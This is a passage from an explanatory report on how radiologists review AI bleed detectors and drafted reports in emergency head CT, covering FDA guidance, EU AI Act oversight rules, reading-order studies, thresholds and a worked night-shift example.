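Only a quick look fits easily into a busy shift, but a lawyer could use its timing against the radiologist, as in the Florida case. For a scan with 774 images, 74 seconds averages less than a tenth of a second per image, even if the radiologist sensibly spent all of it on the spot the software had marked.

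A first reading without AI is also hard to combine with triage software, because the radiologist would have to either avoid seeing the alert or read the scan already knowing what the software found.

Like a false flag, a full second reading delays the next patient. A patient harmed by that delay is unlikely to sue the radiologist, because the delay won't appear in that patient's report. Fear of a lawsuit therefore encourages radiologists to spend time on the scan in front of them, even though patients in the queue then wait longer.

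A recorded first opinion can also count against the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist suspects a thin bleed, sees that the AI result is negative, and changes the report to "no bleed". If the bleed was real, anyone reading the record can see that the radiologist had the right answer and gave it up. Bernstein's team tested only a case in which the radiologist was wrong both before and after seeing the AI result.

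### What the FDA says about time-critical decisions

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, but as guidance it isn't legally binding. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the one issued on January 6.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

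1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

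According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have time for the review that criterion requires. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version addressed urgency under the third criterion, and that the move makes little difference to the FDA's overall approach. The agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

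The FDA also states that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and people in a hurry sometimes relied on AI less. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because someone without time to review a recommendation must accept or reject it without review.

Software that detects bleeds or lung clots analyses medical images, so it fails the first criterion and is a device however much time the user has. Urgency matters more for software that works from the radiologist's written findings. One FDA example is a program that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. That program is a device, partly because the decision is time-critical. By contrast, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's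 findings into a draft summary for review, unless the software also analyses the image.

The FDA treats time pressure as a reason to regulate the AI product, but its guidance doesn't give the radiologist more time or specify how long a review should take.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, current text) requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Manufacturers must enable users to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override it, and stay aware of automation bias.

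Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from some remote identification systems, such as those that recognize faces, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing. The article does not require two people to confirm a suspected brain bleed flagged by AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the duty to enable awareness of this bias falls awkwardly on the manufacturer, because the bias occurs where people use the system and is caused partly by how their work is organised. A manufacturer can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce the hospital's backlog of scans.

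The hospital also has duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces a rule requiring those who use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rule doesn't mention time, though a court might decide that "support" includes it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. In radiology, a reading recorded before the radiologist sees the AI's result could show what they would have reported without it. A later scan can't show this, though it may show what the patient had.

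These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most AI-enabled devices, including diagnostic imaging software, count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the start date for such products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

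Even then, many existing tools will be exempt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the start date, without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030. A manufacturer could therefore keep the exemption by leaving an older, less accurate bleed detector unchanged, since improving it might count as a significant design change.

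The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, with the medical device rules as the main framework.

### Whether a review can take seconds

A radiologist can sometimes review an AI flag properly in seconds, for example when it marks a large clot in a main lung artery. Reviewing an AI-negative result always takes longer because the radiologist has to read the whole scan.

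If the rule requires the radiologist to review the basis for the AI's recommendation, even an hour may not be enough. The radiologist can judge from the images whether there is a bleed, but usually can't find out why the software flagged it. In practice, human review of an image-reading AI has to mean checking its answer.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to enable people to override the software. An override button could satisfy this on paper, even though a radiologist with 20 scans waiting may not have time to find out when to use it. A hospital could learn more by measuring how many of the software's errors its radiologists catch. The Moscow radiologists caught every bleed the software missed, whereas a typical reader in the eye-tracking experiment with mammograms overlooked more than half of the cancers the AI had missed. Both groups would satisfy a rule that only required a human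 to review every scan.

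## Reading arrangements meant to prevent misplaced trust

A hospital can decide before a shift starts when the radiologist sees the AI's result, which results appear, and who rereads the scan if the radiologist and the AI disagree. With rules like these, radiologists have to decide less often whether to trust the AI while they are reading a scan. Some of the rules take almost no time to follow, but several reduce one kind of error and make another more likely.

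### Reading first, then seeing the result

In one arrangement, the radiologist opens the scan with the AI's result hidden, records a provisional answer, then sees the result and can change the answer. This is meant to stop the radiologist anchoring on a wrong flag or a wrong negative. In Swaroop's puzzles, time pressure raised over-reliance less among people who had answered before seeing the AI's suggestion.

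*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and the others had to give their own answers before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its results. They took no longer overall, which surprised the researchers.

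The main objection is that answering before seeing the AI's result makes radiologists less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. The AI in this experiment was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its result from the start did slightly better. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That could be dangerous in an emergency department, where the AI is sometimes right to flag a scan that looks clear.

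Reading order made very little difference for life-threatening findings on the dogs' X-rays. If that holds for people, the order may matter less for a large bleed than for a doubtful one. The X-rays were unusually hard to read because the researchers favoured images on which experts had disagreed. The readers also had no queue of cases waiting.

### Sorting the queue without showing why

A hospital that wants to combine triage software with an independent first reading has to hide the flag from the radiologist. The software can still move the scan up the queue, but without showing a banner or preview. This adds no reading time and prevents the radiologist from being swayed by a false flag or reassured by a negative result.

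A scan's position in the queue may still reveal that the AI flagged it. A hospital could move a few unflagged scans up at random as decoys, but each one would delay the reading of another patient's scan.

A flag that the radiologist never sees also can't help catch missed bleeds. Suppose again that 5% of 10,000 head CTs show a bleed and the software has the German detector's error rates, and that the radiologist misses 5% of bleeds. The software flags 23 of the 25 bleeds that the radiologist misses, but with the flags hidden, nothing would prompt a second look at them.

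No study seems to have compared hidden and visible flags in the same emergency queue. Sridharan and colleagues combined sorting the list with proposing findings, so their time savings don't measure the effect of sorting alone.

### Checking the report against the AI

The hospital can catch those 23 bleeds by comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's finished report. If the software flagged a bleed that the report doesn't mention, the scan goes back to a radiologist. In the example this happens about 380 times, or 16 to 17 times for each missed bleed. Finding one missed bleed takes about 20 minutes if each check takes 74 seconds, and more than two hours if each scan gets a full second reading.

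Breast screening in Germany uses a similar check. If a radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompts the radiologist to look again. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified.

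Software that reads only the text of a report can catch a bleed that is described but left out of the conclusion, but not one that the radiologist never saw. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), such software flagged 90 of 638 reports, six of them for critical problems. Most of the flags were for mismatches within or between sections.

Using AI to check reports against the images is at an earlier stage. *RADAR* (2026) introduces what its authors believe is the first benchmark for whether AI can determine if a CT supports a proposed correction to a preliminary report. It cites evidence that about 2.6% of emergency readings contain a discrepancy serious enough to notify the treating doctor directly. That would be one or two on a shift of 50 scans.

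Human reviewers also miss errors. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals who review more than 100 reports a day, and cites research in which experienced radiologists missed up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors.

The strongest objection to a later check is its timing. If the check runs overnight and someone reviews the disagreements at 8 a.m., the hospital can call back a patient who went home with a thin bleed, but it is too late to help a stroke patient who received tenecteplase at 3 a.m. For the stroke patient, the comparison has to happen before the radiologist tells the stroke team that the scan is clear. The checking rule described earlier favours taking the extra minute in this case because giving the drug is irreversible.

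### Fewer false flags, or no answer at all

A higher threshold means fewer false flags and more missed bleeds. Suppose it halves the German software's false flags and lowers its sensitivity from 93.6% to 88%. (These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is typical.)

| Per 10,000 head CTs, 500 with a bleed | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 468 | 440 |
| False flags | 361 | 180 |
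| Flags that are right | 56% | 71% |
| AI-negative results that are wrong | 1 in 290 | 1 in 156 |

A higher threshold would save radiologists almost four hours on false flags, at 74 seconds each. But 28 more bleeds would go unflagged and wait their turn in the queue, and the radiologist would miss one or two of them with nothing to prompt another look. Negative results would also be wrong nearly twice as often, while radiologists might trust the software more because its flags were more accurate. A department with a long queue, whose radiologists skim AI-negative scans, should probably keep the lower threshold. The higher one would help more where radiologists dismiss every flag. The hospital may need the manufacturer to change the threshold.

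Software can also give no result when its confidence is low. The German screening software labels clearly normal mammograms and leaves doubtful ones unlabelled. This targets the mid-range results that did the most harm in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment. It takes no extra time, since radiologists read scans without a result as usual.

If the software gives no answer on the hardest scans, the radiologist gets no help with them and may trust its other answers more. Radiologists in the German programme spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal. Those were presumably easier to read, so the short times don't prove carelessness. In an emergency department, the software would also need to display "not assessed" rather than leave a blank.

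### Monitoring the tool and teaching its mistakes

To monitor a tool, the hospital regularly compares its output with the signed reports, has a senior radiologist settle the disagreements, and tells the readers whether the tool or the report was right. This is meant to correct trust that no longer matches the tool's accuracy, for example after an update. In the example, there are about 500 disagreements per 10,000 scans, including those where only the radiologist reported a bleed. Reviewing them at 74 seconds each would take about ten hours.

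Counting disagreements without settling who was right takes less work, but the hospital then can't tell whether radiologists are learning or deferring to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to leave this question open.

Bleeds that both the radiologist and the software miss are much harder to find. If the software misses half of the bleeds that the radiologist misses, about one in 725 scans that both call clear shows a bleed, and finding one would take over 100 hours of re-reading. Searching the records for patients who came back with a bleed is far quicker, but it overlooks those who recovered at home or went to another hospital.

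Feedback on individual radiologists can also mislead. In the text-checking study, the software flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's, a difference that could reflect carelessness, dictation style or the kind of scans each one read. Showing the whole department the same set of settled cases would probably be better. There is little direct evidence that such feedback reduces over-reliance.

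Training can use those cases too. At the Danish hospital, thickened membranes and calcium in the choroid plexus would account for about eight of the 15 flags on a shift. An hour with examples could help radiologists dismiss those eight quickly. A session on the software's misses could teach them to look for thin bleeds along the inside of the skull.

General instruction about the AI is probably not enough. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists had to correctly answer ten questions about the task and the AI's output before they began, but wrong AI results still misled some of them. Lessons about specific AI errors carry a risk too, because a radiologist who has learned to dismiss bright spots in the choroid plexus may also dismiss real blood beside them. Such lessons also go out of date when the manufacturer updates the software.

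### Giving the AI and the radiologist separate jobs

In a July 2025 editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a more drastic proposal. They argue that AI and radiologists should do different parts of the work, because combining their judgments on the same scan has often failed to improve diagnosis. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). He and Topol describe three models for dividing the work.

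In the AI-first model, the software starts the work, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then reads the scan. A summary that mentions a blood thinner or an earlier bleed would help an emergency radiologist judge how likely a flag is to be right. But Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that, according to the editorial, AI has to handle such context much better before hospitals can use it widely. RSNA's example is a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight before the radiologist does, which is the same order in which hurried people copied the most bad advice.

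In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI then writes the report or suggests follow-up. This looks like the best fit for emergency work today, because a radiologist who has just seen a bleed on the left can quickly spot a sentence that puts it on the right. One product of this kind writes the report's conclusion from the radiologist's dictation, and Imaging Technology News quotes an estimate that it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. This arrangement would not catch a bleed the radiologist missed, so it would also need a check against the images.

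Rajpurkar and Topol prefer the third model, case allocation, in which AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two handle the rest together. The AI might clear normal scans, or the hospital might divide the work by risk or complexity. The German mammography screening results offer some support. When researchers recalculated them as if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI labelled normal, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls were 15% lower.

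Case allocation is poorly suited to emergency head CT because a bleed detector looks for only one condition. In the example, the software clears 9,171 of the 10,000 scans. Skipping them all would save about 1,300 hours of reading but leave 32 bleeds unreported. If another 2% of the cleared scans showed something else important, the hospital would miss one important finding for roughly every six hours saved. US triage software isn't allowed to remove scans from the queue anyway. Case allocation would need software that can recognise a normal scan, which is much harder than checking for blood.

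Simulations suggest the gains may be small even for chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used stored radiologist data to choose between AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. When human time carried no penalty, the best allocation scored 0.025 higher, on a scale up to 1, than using one method for everything. For one of the two findings tested, AI alone scored as well as the allocation.

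Separate roles also create new disagreements for someone to settle, and a radiologist working alone overnight has no one to settle them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a person as the first of two readers. Final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. But when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. The paper also cites a trial in which replacing the second reader with AI increased arbitration (further review when readers disagree) by 38%.

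Many radiologists object to giving up control at all. In the interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues, 15 of 18 stressed human oversight, and several warned against sending unreviewed AI results to doctors or patients. *Radiologist burnout* adds that radiologists may suffer "moral injury" if they hand over readings to a system they know to be imperfect. It also says that AI performs less well on poor images and rare lesions, both of which turn up in emergency departments.

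Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a2z Radiology AI (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*). The proposal does have one advantage, in that it moves the decision about trust from a radiologist who has only a minute to a hospital that can study its own data first. But the disappointing results of shared reading don't show that separate roles do better, and the authors call for pilot programmes to find out.

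### Starting from a drafted report

Drafting software instead gives the radiologist a complete draft report, which they open alongside the images, correct and sign. A bleed detector checks only for bleeding, while a draft may also state that there is no fracture, tumour or sign of a stroke. The draft is mainly meant to save time, though it can also include a finding the radiologist would have missed.

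AI drafts of chest X-ray reports are approaching the quality of radiologists' reports. In one large study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The gap was wider in an evaluation cited by the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), where the rates were 65.4% and 79.6%. CT is harder, and *RadMatch* (2026) found that most of the CT models it scored left more significant errors than a template that calls everything normal without using the scan.

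HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* covers a US health system where X-ray reports took an average of 160 seconds with AI drafts and 189 without. This saving of 29 seconds is much smaller than the minute and a half in the Singapore experiment. Reviewers found no difference in accuracy across 800 of the US reports.

Few studies have deliberately given radiologists drafts containing errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which one radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CTs, starting from either a normal template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and put one to three errors into half of them. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, but one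 reader's average rose from 947 seconds to 1,015.

The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates, or about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. Those counts are far too small to show that drafts are safe. The paper doesn't report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected. The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which makes a false finding easy to notice but doesn't help readers spot a missing one. Rajpurkar and three coauthors work for a2z Radiology AI.

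The largest evaluation so far, of Aidoc's drafting software First Read, covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Specialists graded the reports without knowing which radiologists had used a draft.

| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports the reviewers agreed with | 97.0% | 94.5% |
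| CT reports with a discrepancy likely to matter | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| X-ray reports the reviewers agreed with | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| X-ray reports with a discrepancy likely to matter | 3.3% | 4.8% |

That would be 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CTs, a large benefit if the drafts caused it. But the figures come from a November 30, 2026 announcement by Aidoc, which has an obvious interest in the result. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and no original paper appears to be public. "Peer review" here means that radiologists graded other radiologists' reports, not that a journal vetted the study. It isn't clear who funded the study or how scans ended up in each group. If radiologists could choose when to use a draft, they may have used drafts on easier scans.

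The published results also don't show what happened when a draft was wrong, and there is no sign that anyone planted errors to test this. Suppose 4% of the CT drafts contained an important error and radiologists signed half of those drafts without correcting them. That would account for 2.0 of the 2.4 percentage points. Alternatively, radiologists may have corrected every wrong draft, and the remaining errors had nothing to do with the AI. The average is the same in both cases, but in the first, a busier night could quickly lead radiologists to sign more wrong drafts.

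Radiologists may also edit less as they get used to drafts. In an experiment with 756 chest X-rays, five radiologists accepted a considerably larger share of drafts unchanged over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers read this as growing confidence and called for studies of how it affects diagnosis. Sánchez suspects that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

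Software design could help prevent misplaced trust. The software in Singapore showed each finding separately, with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist had to agree or disagree with the finding before it went into the report. The radiologist therefore had to make a decision about everything the AI found, but not about anything it missed.

### One head CT on a night shift

At ten past three, a 70-year-old woman has a head CT for sudden right-sided weakness. The stroke team has tenecteplase ready and is waiting to hear whether she has a bleed.

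Suppose first that the hospital hides the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded an answer, then shows any flag that contradicts that answer. The software has wrongly flagged calcium in the choroid plexus as a bleed. The radiologist records "no bleed", and the flag appears with a box around the bright spot. An older scan shows the same spot, so the radiologist rejects the flag and calls the team. The second look takes about a minute, during which the patient loses some brain tissue if she has a large clot, but she still gets the drug.

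Now suppose the software has missed a thin bleed along the skull. The radiologist sees and records the bleed before knowing what the AI found. The hospital has chosen not to display negative results at this point, so the radiologist isn't tempted to withdraw the finding, and the team withholds the drug. If the radiologist also misses the bleed, no disagreement triggers a second look. A senior radiologist may find it in the morning, hours after the patient has received the drug.

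When AI drafts the report, the radiologist starts from the AI's answer. If the draft mistakes calcium for fresh blood, the radiologist can look at that spot, compare it with the older scan and delete the sentence. A missed thin bleed is harder to catch, because the draft says "no acute hemorrhage", as it would for a normal scan. The radiologist will find the bleed only by searching the whole scan as if there were no draft.

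Having the same software check its draft later wouldn't help, because it would probably miss the same bleed again. The hospital could have another company's bleed detector check the scan before the radiologist signs the report, which would catch the error as long as the two products don't miss the same bleeds.
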